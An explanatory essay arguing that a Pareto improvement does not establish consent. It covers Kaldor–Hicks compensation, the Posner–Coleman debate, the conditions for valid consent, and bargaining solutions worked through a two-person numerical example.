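# Pareto Improvements and Consent: Why Making Everyone Better Off Does Not Show That Everyone Would Agree

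## Pareto improvements, the status quo and consent

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Economists like the idea because it spares them the hard task of weighing one person's gain against another's loss. People who use it often also infer that everyone affected by such a change would agree to it, has in effect already agreed, or at least has no grounds to refuse. Whether this inference from benefit to consent is sound matters to anyone who decides for others and wants to claim their agreement.

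The step from agreeing that a policy is better to agreeing to adopt it can be easy to miss. *Pareto Concepts*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides on public policy, first makes the more careful claim that when one policy is better for some and worse for none, "everyone should be able to agree that policy is better". It later gives an example in which a mayor wants to pay teachers by test scores and a teachers' union wants pay by seniority. The mayor's utility is 10 from performance pay and 2 from seniority pay, while the union's is 1 and 6. With a transfer of ten million to the teachers, performance pay is worth 5 to the mayor and 7 to the union, so both do better than under seniority pay. The slides present such a transfer as a way to "get both to agree", this time to the deal itself. The union might well accept it, but it might also ask for twelve million.

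Ordinary trade makes the inference from mutual benefit to agreement look safer than it is. Sanders (2021), in *The Problem with Pareto*, imagines one person with chickens and another with cows. The first gives up five chickens for a cow only if the cow is worth more to them, and the second accepts only if the chickens are worth more to them, so the trades that take place are Pareto improvements. Agreement here shows that both people benefit, but they may not agree to every trade that would benefit them both. The cow's owner may hold out for six chickens, or may dislike the neighbour and keep the cow.

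### Ann and Ben

Utility here is a number that represents a person's preferences. If she prefers option x to option y, x gets the higher number, and if she is indifferent, the two numbers are equal. The numbers represent only her ranking of the options. They do not measure pleasure, and one person's 6 cannot be compared with another's.

Option x is a Pareto improvement over option y if Uᵢ(x) ≥ Uᵢ(y) for every person i and Uᵢ(x) > Uᵢ(y) for at least one, where Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility under x. This is the weak form, which allows some people to be no better off than before. A strict Pareto improvement makes everyone better off. The difference matters for consent because someone who gains nothing from a change has no reason of their own to agree to it.

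An option is Pareto optimal (many economists write "Pareto efficient") if no available option is a Pareto improvement over it. The Pareto optimal options form the Pareto frontier. An aggregation rule, such as a voting system, turns many people's preferences into a collective ranking or choice. The Pareto criterion requires that such a rule never choose an option when another available option is a Pareto improvement over it.

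An example with two people and six options is enough to show how these ideas differ. Ann and Ben are at the status quo, S, which is the situation before any change. They can either stay there or move to one of five other options.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Pareto improvement over S? | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (status quo) | 2 | 2 | – | No |
| D | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| A | 9 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
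| B | 3 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 11 | 1 | No | Yes |

D, A, B and C each give both people more than 2, so each is a strict Pareto improvement over S. C is also a Pareto improvement over D, because it gives both people 6 instead of 4. A and B are not Pareto improvements over D, because Ben would get one point less under A than under D, and Ann would get one point less under B.

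Ann prefers A to C and C to B, while Ben ranks the three in the reverse order. They disagree about every pair, so Pareto comparison cannot rank A, B and C against each other. Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing among such options, but each rule needs some principle beyond the Pareto comparison.

Comparing or adding two people's utilities requires the further assumption that they lie on a common scale. Without it, we can't say that C is the fair choice because it gives both people 6, or that A, B, C and E are equally good because each pair adds up to 12. If all of Ann's numbers were multiplied by a hundred, they would represent her preferences just as well and every Pareto comparison in the table would stay the same, but C would no longer give both people the same number, and the four totals would no longer be equal.

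E gives Ann 11, more than any other option does, so any move away from E would make her worse off. E is therefore Pareto optimal, yet it leaves Ben at 1, below the 2 he has already. A Pareto optimal option can thus make someone worse off than the status quo. *Pareto Concepts* gives an example with three people, whose utilities are (2, 3, 1) under policy y, (5, 1, 4) under x and (4, 7, 1) under z. Policy y is not Pareto optimal, since z is better for two people and the same for the third. Policy x is Pareto optimal, but a move from y to x drops the second person from 3 to 1. Sanders gives the extreme example of a world in which an absolute monarch holds all the wealth and power and everybody else barely subsists. That world is also Pareto optimal, because any redistribution would make the monarch worse off.

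Calling an outcome "Pareto optimal" does not suggest that anyone would agree to it, so any argument from Pareto comparisons to consent has to start from Pareto improvements.

### Better off than what?

A Pareto improvement is always relative to a baseline, the situation against which one measures gains and losses. The baseline need not be the status quo. Four options are Pareto improvements over S, only C is an improvement over D, and no option is an improvement over A, B, C or E. Option A is a gain for Ben compared with S and a loss compared with C, although the utilities in the table are the same either way.

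Bargaining theorists use a third term, the disagreement point, for what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In the example, S is all three, because Ann and Ben stay at S unless they agree on something else. In real disputes the three often differ, and the choice of baseline can determine the outcome of the argument.

In *Pareto Fail*, Bruenig criticises the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's defence of private property. When somebody fences off land that everyone could use, everyone else loses access to it, so the act is not a Pareto improvement over the moment before. Nozick replies that private ownership makes the economy so much more productive that the people it shuts out end up better off. Bruenig objects that this reply replaces the comparison between fenced and open land with one between a whole system of ownership, in the medium and long run, and a hypothetical world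 without that system, and calls the switch a sleight of hand. Even if Nozick is right about the long run, a person who has just lost her grazing might fairly ask why her baseline should be that hypothetical world rather than the field she had yesterday or some other way of sharing it.

### What consent is

Consent changes what other people may do. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes it as releasing people from duties. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to cut a patient open, and the patient's consent lifts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing a particular thing to her, under a certain description. Preference lacks this structure, since Ben can prefer rain to sunshine without permitting anybody to do anything.

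Actual consent is an act by which a person allows others to do something to her that they would otherwise have no permission to do. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* (1998), divides it into express consent, such as a signature or a raised hand, and tacit consent, which a person can give by silence or inaction if the situation offers a clear and uncoerced choice. Some philosophers think that the right state of mind is enough for consent, while others require some outward sign of it. Medical practice tends to require a sign, though not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe can be enough.

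Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give under stated conditions, whether or not she has given any. Simmons distinguishes three kinds by their conditions:

- what fully rational people would consent to (ideal);
- what real people could or would have consented to if someone had pressed them for an answer (counterfactual);
- what real people would have consented to if they had been able (dispositional), as when doctors treat an unconscious accident victim.

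Simmons holds that only the dispositional kind justifies anything by consent. Appealing to either of the other two amounts to arguing that the arrangement is good or acceptable, and mentioning consent makes that argument no stronger or weaker.

Simmons lists five conditions that even actual consent must meet to be binding. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent to do so and act voluntarily, without coercion or exploitation. The content of the agreement must also be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely someone entered into it. Simmons does not list being better off as a condition of consent or as a substitute for it.

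### The inference in five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning from benefit to consent goes like this for each person whom a change affects:

1. The change makes her better off.
2. So she prefers it to the status quo.
3. So she would accept it over every alternative open to her.
4. So she consents to it.
5. So it may be done.

Option A takes Ben from 2 under the status quo, S, to 3. Whether this makes him better off depends on the baseline, and A makes him worse off if the baseline is C. If utility just represents preference, Ben prefers A to S whenever A gives him more utility. But if an official has measured his health or income instead, he may be better off by that measure without preferring A, just as a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would plainly be good for her health. Ben could also prefer A to S and still not accept it over B or C, which are also available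 and would give him 9 and 6. Even if he liked A best of all, he would not yet have consented, because consent is an act and not a preference. His consent would not settle whether the change may go ahead either, since someone may have deceived or threatened him, or the change may wrong a third person whom nobody asked.

People rarely write down all five lines and instead go straight from the first to the last, or from the first to the fourth. This seems natural because each line sometimes follows from the one before. For example, someone who has only one offer, is given honest information about it and cares only about the outcome will probably accept a Pareto improvement.

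There is also a problem with treating a shared preference as agreement. Under the Pareto principle, society should follow any preference that all its members share. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that this takes no account of whether they share their reasons. Suppose that D is a new road. Ann wants it because she expects it to bring traffic past her shop, and Ben wants it because he expects it to take traffic away from his house next door. Both prefer D to S, but at least one of them is wrong about the traffic. If they discussed their expectations, one of them could stop preferring D.

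### From Pareto to Kaldor

In *Welfare Economics*, a lecture on the history of the field, Medema (2023) traces Pareto optimality to the 1906 *Manual of Political Economy*, where Pareto wrote of "maximum ophelimity", his term for maximum economic satisfaction. The concept let economists judge changes without adding up or comparing different people's utilities. But infinitely many positions count as optimal, and the concept gives no guidance on which is best. Economists can use it only to identify improvements from a given position.

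In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that different people's utilities cannot be compared, which seemed to leave economic science with only the Pareto criterion. But as the economist Feldman points out, most real policy choices produce both gainers and losers, and the Pareto criterion cannot rank the options in those cases.

Nicholas Kaldor brought consent into the debate in 1939, when he proposed a way around Robbins's objection. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts, Roy Harrod had written the year before about the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain. Harrod argued that to say the community gained more than the landlords lost, one has to treat everyone involved as equal in some sense, which Robbins had ruled out. Kaldor replied that no such comparison is necessary, because it is enough that the winners could compensate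 the losers and still be better off. Any policy that raises total wealth, in the words Medema quotes, "could be carried out in such a way as to secure unanimous consent".

*Pareto Concepts* illustrates this with a trade example. Under protection, capital gets 4 and labour 9. Under free trade, capital gets 12 and labour 2. If we assume for the moment that utility can be transferred like money, so that one side gains exactly what the other gives up, capital can transfer 7.5 to labour. That leaves capital with 4.5 and labour with 9.5, each half a unit more than under protection. Any transfer between 7 and 8 would leave both better off than under protection, so free trade passes Kaldor's test.

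But the test does not require anyone to make the payment. Kaldor left that decision to politicians, and if they decide against it, labour falls from 9 to 2. The consent in Kaldor's sentence is to free trade with compensation, but the policy that passes the test may be free trade without it. On the same assumption about utility, option E also passes, because Ann could pay Ben 2 out of her 11 and put them both at their levels in option A. Ben has not consented to option E without that payment, which leaves him at 1.

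That gap is well known. A second gap, within the compensated version, gets less attention. Suppose capital does pay the 7.5. Kaldor's phrase presupposes that labour, now half a unit better off, would agree, but labour might reasonably want 7.9. Anyone who infers unanimous consent solely from the fact that everyone gains takes all five steps without examining any of them.

John Hicks called the compensation test "a perfectly objective test" and proposed approving every policy that passed it. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that, if nobody pays the compensation, a change and its reversal can both pass the test. The Kaldor–Hicks test nevertheless became the basis for cost-benefit analysis, and Medema describes it as the policy criterion economists still use. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner later directly defended a link between efficiency and consent.

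White (2009), in *Pareto, Consent, and Respect for Dignity*, applies the objection to the Pareto standard itself, where there are no uncompensated losers. White argues that officials and economists usually apply this standard without seeking actual consent, relying instead on hypothetical consent inferred from the preferences or levels of wellbeing they impute to people. Following Immanuel Kant, White holds that this fails to respect the dignity of people who can choose for themselves. An official with the table of utilities can see that D would be good for both Ann and Ben, and can move them there without speaking to either.

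## Why being made better off is not the same as consenting

An official who has moved Ann and Ben to D without asking them might still claim that they consented. Richard Posner offered the best-known argument for claims of this sort. Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, set out to show that judges who pick the most efficient legal rule respect people's choices as well as making society richer. Consent, on this view, is the "operational basis" of Pareto superiority. (Lawyers and economists call x Pareto superior to y when x is a Pareto improvement over y.)

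"Operational" means that in practice we use consent to detect improvements, because nobody can observe utility directly. If one person sells another a tomato for two dollars, and the sale affects nobody else, their agreement is evidence that both gained.

Most legal rules do not come about like this, and many of them leave somebody with a loss. Posner compared the losers to someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins nothing. If there was no fraud or duress, she has consented to the loss, because she accepted the chance of a prize as compensation in advance. Posner thought many losses in a market economy work the same way. A manufacturer loses customers when a rival brings out a better product, but the profits of the trade already include a premium for that risk.

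Posner applies the same reasoning to accident law. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay only for the accidents they cause through carelessness, while under strict liability they pay for any harm they cause. Suppose negligence is the cheaper system, so every driver pays less for insurance. A driver injured by a careful motorist will get nothing from that motorist, and would have done better under strict liability. But her lower premiums have compensated her in advance, so on Posner's view she has consented to this loss too.

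These examples involve different degrees of consent. The ticket buyer paid for a ticket on terms she knew, and the manufacturer at least chose the trade. The driver only paid a lower premium, which she would have done whatever she thought of the negligence rule.

The lottery may also be a poor model for other risks. Katz (1990), in *The Assumption of Risk Argument*, observes that people who lose a lottery are sorry but would not think of complaining, whereas people who have knowingly taken other risks often feel entitled to complain. If accepting a gamble always amounted to accepting the loss, this difference would be hard to explain.

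### Compensation without consent

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman replied the same year in *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization*. If everyone affected by a change agrees to it knowing what it involves, that is good evidence that the change is a Pareto improvement. Posner's argument also depends on the converse, that everyone affected by a Pareto improvement has consented to it. Coleman distinguished three ways a Pareto improvement can come about, only one of which involves consent.

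- **Free exchange.** Two informed people trade, as with the tomato, and both consent.
- **No exchange, but full compensation.** One person imposes a loss on another and then pays enough to make it good. The victim ends up no worse off, and the person who pays may still come out ahead.
- **No exchange and no compensation.** Somebody gains and nobody loses, so there is nothing to compensate. If a farmer drains a marsh on her own land and the village next to it has fewer mosquitoes, the villagers are better off, though nobody asked them.

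So people consent to some Pareto improvements, but that doesn't show that they would consent to all of them, or that they ever consent because a change is a Pareto improvement. The tomato buyer agrees because she wants a tomato at that price, and she may not care whether the seller gains.

Coleman's example of compensation without exchange is a traffic accident. Suppose a driver in a hurry hits a pedestrian and pays damages that leave her as well off overall as she was before. If arriving on time was worth more to the driver than the damages, the episode is a Pareto improvement. But the pedestrian does not consent to the collision by accepting the money. The collision had already happened, and the driver owes her damages because she had not agreed to it. If she had agreed, as a stunt performer might, she would probably have no claim.

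This example reflects a disagreement about what rights protect. Amadae (2016), in *Prisoners of Reason*, quotes a later passage in which Coleman says that, on the classical liberal view, paying someone for what you took without his consent never respects his rights. On the economic view, the payment may sometimes give him everything he was entitled to, and so make the taking legitimate. Full compensation leaves the victim with nothing to complain about if a right protects only a level of welfare, but not if it also gives her a say in what happens to her, since she can be fully compensated without having had that say.

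Accepting compensation in advance does not amount to consenting to the loss, although it looks closer to consent because the person takes the benefit before the loss occurs. Coleman described someone who buys a house cheaply because it is in a high-crime area. The low price compensates her for the risk of burglary, which she knew about when she bought. If accepting that compensation meant consenting to the loss, a burglar who then broke in would do her no wrong, but he obviously would. She accepted the risk of burglary, but she did not release anyone from the duty to stay out of her house.

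The lottery ticket is different because the buyer agrees, when she buys it, that the organiser may keep her stake if her number does not come up. She consents to the loss by accepting those terms, however good or bad the odds are.

A defender of Posner could answer that the burglar is the wrong comparison, since Posner was defending legal rules, not crimes. Perhaps the house buyer consents to the local system of policing, and drivers consent to the negligence rule. This version of the claim is fairer, but it still requires some act by which they consented. Buying a house or paying a premium does not seem to be such an act, especially when every insurer in the country operates under the same rule.

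Posner answered Coleman and other critics in 1981 and restated the argument that year in *The Economics of Justice*. When getting everyone's express consent is impractical, Posner looks for implied consent by asking whether the people affected would have agreed to the rule if bargaining had cost nothing. His model is a judge who fills a gap in a contract by working out what the parties would have wanted. But those parties had actually agreed to a contract. Without one, the consent is only hypothetical, and Coleman thought hypothetical consent added nothing to the argument from efficiency.

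### When the loser can name a price

Compensation in advance and actual consent do coincide in one kind of case. *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings* (Craswell 1992) distinguishes rules that apply only if two parties make an agreement from rules that fix what each party has before any bargaining starts.

Two remedies for a broken contract are money equal to the value of what the injured party was promised and specific performance, which lets her insist that the other side do the work. Suppose a right to specific performance would be worth 500 to a customer and would cost a builder 300 on average. If the builder raises the price by any amount between 300 and 500, both are better off than under the money remedy. An increase of 400 leaves each 100 better off. How they divide the gain depends on their bargaining abilities, but the builder can refuse to sign if the price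 is too low.

A rule that lets a factory pollute the land around it is different. The factory might gain more than the neighbours lose, but the neighbours have no contract with it, so they cannot demand a better price in return for accepting the rule. The same is true of most accident law, including the law that applies to the pedestrian. Craswell points out that, for this reason, such rules can leave people with net losses.

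Craswell's concern is efficiency, but the distinction matters for consent too. The builder consents to the contract by signing it, and her signature counts as consent because she could have refused. If a court imposed the contract on her at the higher price, she would gain just as much without consenting.

Even the builder's gain is an average. Craswell notes that economists usually apply the Pareto criterion to people's prospects before they know how a risk will turn out. A builder who used the wrong brand of pipe and must tear down a house to replace it may end up far worse off than she would have under the other remedy. But she did agree to this risk, on terms that spelled out what her customer could demand.

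### Choosing and governing oneself

Posner valued consent partly because it respects autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. The legal scholar Robin West challenged this connection in *Authority, Autonomy, and Choice* (1985). West contrasted Posner's picture of people who choose in order to improve their lives with Franz Kafka's characters, who often agree to things that humiliate or destroy them. The hero of "A Hunger Artist", for example, willingly starves himself in a cage before a paying public. In West's reading, people often consent because they want to submit to authority. If so, their consent is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for them or that they are directing their own lives.

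In a reply the next year, Posner objected that Kafka's fiction is not a guide to how people behave in ordinary markets. That seems right in one respect, since we cannot learn from a short story how many people sign contracts out of deference. But West's point does not depend on cases as strange as that of Kafka's hunger artist. Harrison (1996), in *Piercing Pareto Superiority*, describes a Florida case in which a woman named Bratton hired a removal company. When the movers came, they asked her to sign a document that limited the company's liability to $1.25 per pound. Her belongings were later destroyed. At trial, she said that no one had stopped her from reading the document, but that the house was cold and the men were tired and in a hurry to leave. The trial court sided with her, but the state's supreme court reversed.

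Bratton consented in the legal sense when she signed, but her signature is much weaker evidence that she preferred the cheap liability limit to a better one, because she never compared them. So Posner's inference from consent to improvement can fail even when the consent is actual.

### What makes consent valid

Katz writes in *Choice, consent, and cycling* that consent turns a theft into a gift, and a battery into surgery, sport or massage. Consent covers only what the person agreed to. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a Minnesota case from 1905, a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead. The court accepted that the operation was skilful and successful, but still held that it was a battery because she had not consented to it.

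Someone can gain from a change even if she was misinformed, coerced or not competent to agree to it. Suppose a mechanic invents a fault to sell a customer new brakes, and her old brakes happen to be about to fail. The repair may save her life, but her consent is defective because she agreed to it on the basis of a lie. To give valid consent, she needed accurate information about the facts that bore on her decision, though not about everything to do with brakes.

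Agreement also has to be voluntary to count as consent. When a robber says "your money or your life", he and his victim are both better off if she hands over her wallet than if he shoots her. She prefers to hand it over and does, but she doesn't do so voluntarily, because she is choosing under a threat he had no right to make.

Competence to consent depends on the decision. A patient with mild dementia may be able to agree to a blood test but unable to weigh up heart surgery. Surgery may still be right for her, and her doctors may have good grounds to perform it, but her consent cannot be one of them.

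It is harder to say when poverty or weak bargaining power undermines consent. Harrison discusses *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.*, in which a couple on welfare agreed to pay $900 for a home freezer with a maximum retail value of $300. Credit and insurance charges brought the total to $1,234.80. By the usual reasoning, this was a Pareto improvement, since the couple preferred the freezer to the money and the seller preferred the money. The court found no fraud, but held that the bargain offended the "moral sense of the community". The couple's consent may have been defective, or it may have been valid but the terms too unfair for a court to enforce.

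Katz argues that the Pareto principle is false if there is a good reason to prohibit a deal that everyone concerned wants to make. This follows only if the deal harms nobody outside it. A conspiracy may suit all the conspirators, but it is not a Pareto improvement if it makes their victim worse off.

### Preferring the result and refusing the change

Competent, informed people can also have good reasons to refuse a change whose result they prefer. For example, they may want to make the decision themselves. Suppose a woman's parents pick a husband for her, and he is the man she would have picked. She would rather marry him than stay single, but she may refuse the match because the choice was not her parents' to make. She could later propose to him herself without having changed her mind about him.

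People can also object to how a benefit is provided. Someone may want a job but turn it down when she learns that her father got it for her by calling the director. She would have taken it at the same salary if she had won it in open competition.

A change can benefit someone and still override a right she wants to keep. Suppose a neighbour borrows her car every Tuesday without asking and always returns it with a full tank. She never uses it on Tuesdays and is glad of the petrol. She can still tell him to stop, and if he carries on, he is doing wrong even if he keeps filling the tank. The petrol gives her a reason to consent if he asks, but she can have that reason without having consented.

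People may also refuse a change that would make them better off because accepting it would make them complicit in something they oppose. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. His family needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. George may agree that things would go better if he took the job and still refuse to do the work himself.

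People may also reject a gain because of how it compares with what others get. A worker who wants a 2 percent rise may still vote against a pay deal that gives her one, because it gives 10 percent to colleagues who do the same work. Harrison argues that such comparisons influence whether people reach agreements at all. In one of Harrison's examples, Jane would take $18,000 for her car and Bob would pay up to $20,000, so both would gain at any price in between. But Jane thinks that Bob is well paid and greedy, and Bob knows that Jane got the car free from a wealthy uncle. Each feels that conceding anything on the price would be a gift to the other, so they may fail to agree on one.

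### Putting everything into the preferences

An economist could reasonably reply that people in these examples seem to refuse what they prefer only because the examples describe the outcome too narrowly. The daughter does not prefer "married to him by her parents' decision" to "single". Bob and Jane care about fair treatment as well as money, so a price that feels unfair does not make both of them better off. Harrison expects this reply and associates it with "psychic income", a term for the non-monetary satisfactions that economists add to a person's gains to explain her choices.

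In Ann and Ben's case, the reply treats D as two options, D by agreement and D by order. Suppose Ben's utility is 4 if he and Ann agree on D, and 1 if the official orders it. S gives him 2, so D by agreement is still a Pareto improvement over S, but D by order is not. His refusal of the order therefore no longer shows that anyone would refuse a Pareto improvement.

To cover every possible reason for refusing, each person's utility has to reflect everything that could affect her answer. We write Vᵢ(x) for this utility, where x now describes both the result and how it comes about, and set Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(S) exactly when person i would say yes to x if S were the only alternative. A strict Pareto improvement over S, measured by V, is then by definition a change everyone would say yes to in that comparison, so the inference from improvement to willingness can't fail.

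We can't learn anything new from it either. The improvement was supposed to show that Ben would say yes, but the official must find that out first to establish that x is an improvement. Even then, the official lacks Ben's actual consent, because being willing to say yes is not the same as saying it. If D is worth 4 to Ben partly because he agreed to it, then D is not available on those terms until somebody asks him.

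Improvements also become much harder to find. An official can estimate incomes, journey times or health from records, but can learn little from them about who resents being managed, who feels complicit and who minds a neighbour's larger gain. One sincere objection is enough to stop a change from being a Pareto improvement. Suppose a plan raises the income of 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting so strongly to how it comes about that she would rather do without it. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Counting every preference also means counting preferences about how other people live, which is the starting point of the economist Amartya Sen's liberal paradox.

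Sen raised a more basic problem in the 1977 essay "Rational Fools", from which Harrison quotes. If whatever a person chooses counts as maximising her utility, then an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant are all maximising their own utility. Sen used the word "commitment" for cases in which someone knowingly chooses an option that is worse for her own welfare than another she could choose. George's refusal may well be one. Unemployment has the higher all-inclusive utility for him because he chooses it, although he and his family would be better off if he took the job.

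The five-step inference starts from a change that makes a person better off, so it depends on what "better off" means. If it refers to her welfare, she may be better off and still refuse. If it means only that she would say yes, her refusal is no longer a counterexample, but we lose the original reason for thinking the change was good for her. An economist can measure improvement by income or health and find many improvements, or measure it by all-inclusive preferences and be sure of everyone's willingness. The argument from benefit to consent needs a single measure that does both.

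Even if Ben's preferences reflect everything he cares about, preferring A to the status quo means only that he would agree to A if those were his only two options. He could still turn A down if B and C were also available.

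## When several improvements exclude one another

Suppose an official recommends option A to Ben because it is a Pareto improvement over the status quo, S. Ben would get 3 instead of 2. He asks about B, which would give him 9. B is also a Pareto improvement over S, and so are C and D. The official's argument for A works equally well for B, C and D, but Ann and Ben can have only one of the four.

This is the main reason the inference from benefit to consent fails. If being a Pareto improvement over S were enough to show that Ben accepts an option over every alternative, he would accept A over B, because A is an improvement, and B over A, because B is one too. He can't do both. Many options can be better than the status quo, so being better than it doesn't single any of them out.

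The table of options understates the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben can reach any pair of utilities, x for Ann and y for Ben, on the line x + y = 12, which includes A, B, C and E. Every point on the line from (2, 10) to (10, 2) is a Pareto improvement over S, and Ben's utility varies from 2 to 10 across these points. They are all Pareto optimal too, so considering only Pareto optimal improvements would eliminate D but leave infinitely many others.

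Ann and Ben would both rather settle on a point between those two ends than stay at S, but that doesn't mean they would agree on which point. Two friends may both prefer any holiday together to staying at home, and still stay at home because each holds out for a different destination. Adding lotteries doesn't help much. Ann and Ben could toss a fair coin between A and B, which gives each an expected utility of 6. They could also use a lottery that picks A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise, which gives Ann 7.2 and Ben 4.8. Both people prefer either lottery to S, so they would still have to agree on which lottery to use.

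If A and S are the only options, Ben will probably take A. But often somebody has made them the only options. Suppose Ann can make one final offer and then walk away. She can propose (9.9, 2.1), and Ben gains by accepting, although people in experiments often turn down such offers. If Ben could make the final offer instead, he could propose (2.1, 9.9), and Ann would gain by accepting. Their preferences are the same in both cases, but a different person has the power to remove the other options. An official who shows Ben only A and S is using that power too, so Ben's "yes" to A is weak evidence that he would choose it over the options he was not shown.

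### What a rational bargain requires

Jules Coleman, Posner's critic, took up this problem in the 1992 book *Risks and Wrongs*. As Craswell summarises it, Coleman sets three requirements for rational cooperation:

- **Collective rationality.** The parties leave no possible gains unused.
- **Individual rationality.** Nobody ends up worse off than if they had refused to cooperate.
- **Division rationality.** The parties divide the gains from cooperation according to some rational rule.

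Collective rationality rules out S and D, because both people do better under C than under either. Individual rationality rules out E, because it gives Ben 1 and he could get 2 by refusing. A, B and C meet both requirements, as does any Pareto optimal improvement over the disagreement point, so Pareto comparisons cannot narrow the choice further. Ann and Ben's disagreement about A, B and C is entirely about how to divide the gains.

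Coleman links each requirement to a way a contract can fail. People may not notice that they could both gain, they may not agree on how to share the gain, or one of them may have no reason to keep the agreement. Better information can solve the first problem, but it need not help people who disagree about shares. Ann and Ben may both know every point on the line and still end up at S, because each insists on 9 and there are only 12 to share.

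Coleman thought that anyone who ignored the division problem completely misunderstood rational cooperation. But Craswell points out that Coleman himself hardly considers it when he turns to actual legal problems. Craswell also questions the name, since Coleman never argues that agreeing to some other division would be irrational. If Ben can turn down the division a theory recommends without being irrational, the theory gives us no grounds for treating him as if he had consented.

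### Three ways to divide the gains

Bargaining theorists have proposed exact rules for dividing gains. A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of utilities that two people could reach together and a disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂). A solution is a rule that picks one of these pairs for each problem. Theorists usually defend a solution by listing axioms that sound reasonable and proving that only this rule satisfies them all.

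The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950. It picks the pair that maximises the product of the two people's gains:

(x − d₁)(y − d₂)

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- The result is Pareto optimal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both people get the same (symmetry).
- Changing the units or the zero point of a person's utility makes no difference to the result (scale invariance).
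- Removing options that the rule did not pick makes no difference either (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

The product of the two gains from S is (x − 2)(y − 2). On the line x + y = 12, this equals (x − 2)(10 − x), which is highest at x = 6. The Nash solution is therefore (6, 6), which is option C. Its product is 16, compared with 7 for both A and B.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the most that he or she could hope to gain. If M₁ and M₂ are the highest utilities that Ann and Ben could each get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, it picks the Pareto optimal pair for which

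(x − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂)

This rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but satisfies a monotonicity axiom instead. Under that axiom, if new options become available that don't change the most Ben could get, Ann must not end up with less than before, and the same holds with their roles reversed. From S, M₁ and M₂ are both 10, so Ann and Ben could each gain at most 8. At (6, 6), each gains 4, half of that maximum.

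The egalitarian solution, which Kalai analysed in 1977, gives both people the same gain, as large as possible:

x − d₁ = y − d₂

It satisfies an even stronger monotonicity axiom, under which adding options never leaves anyone worse off, but it violates scale invariance. From S it also picks (6, 6), where both gain 4.

So far the three solutions agree. Now suppose that no option can give Ben more than 6, which rules out B but not C. The Nash solution is still (6, 6), because none of the options ruled out was the solution before. The egalitarian solution is also unchanged. But M₂ has fallen from 10 to 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition becomes (x − 2)/8 = (y − 2)/4, or x = 2y − 2. Together with x + y = 12, this gives about (7.33, 4.67), where each person gets two thirds of his or her greatest possible gain.

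Ann could say that this is fair, because at (6, 6) Ben would get his best possible result while she would get only half of hers. Ben could reply that they were not going to choose any of the options he has lost, so it is strange that losing them leaves him 1.33 worse off. Each complaint sounds reasonable and corresponds to an axiom that the other person's preferred solution violates.

To use the egalitarian solution, we have to know how Ann's gains compare with Ben's, and Pareto comparisons were attractive because they made this unnecessary. If we double all of Ann's numbers, they still represent the same preferences, but her gain now counts as 2(x − 2), so the rule requires 2(x − 2) = y − 2. In the original units, and without the limit on Ben, the solution moves from (6, 6) to about (4.67, 7.33).

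| Solution | From S | Ben limited to 6 | Ann's numbers doubled (result in original units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6, 6) | (7.33, 4.67) | (6, 6) |
| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (4.67, 7.33) |

Every pair in the table is a Pareto improvement over S. If Ann argues for (7.33, 4.67) and Ben for (6, 6), neither can win by pointing out that their proposal makes both better off. They must then argue about which solution to use instead of which option to choose. This may sometimes be easier, because people can accept a rule before they know how it will affect them. But once Ann knows that Ben's benefits are limited, she has the same reason to favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as she had to favour A over C.

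### Where the bargaining starts

All three solutions depend on the disagreement point. Suppose that without an agreement Ann would get 5 and Ben 1, and that there is no limit on Ben's benefits. The Nash solution maximises (x − 5)(y − 1) on the line x + y = 12. The disagreement point adds up to 6, so there are 6 left to share, and the product is highest when each person gains 3. The solution is (8, 4), and the other two rules give the same answer. In general, on this line,

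x = 6 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

so for each point by which Ann's fallback exceeds Ben's, she gets half a point more in the settlement.

The pairs (6, 6) and (8, 4) are both Pareto improvements over (2, 2) and over (5, 1), so someone who only checks that a deal makes both people better off would approve both deals from either starting point. Yet the starting point determines whether Ben gets 6 or 4. It also changes which options pass the check. Measured from (5, 1), E becomes a Pareto improvement because it takes Ann from 5 to 11 and leaves Ben at 1, while B stops being one because it would take Ann down to 3.

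Ann doesn't need a good fallback, as long as Ben's is worse. Suppose she threatens to burn down a barn they share, which would leave her at 1 and Ben at −3. If Ben believes her, the formula again gives (8, 4). Carrying out the threat would hurt them both, but by making it she gets 2 points more than she would by bargaining from S. The deal is still a Pareto improvement over the status quo.

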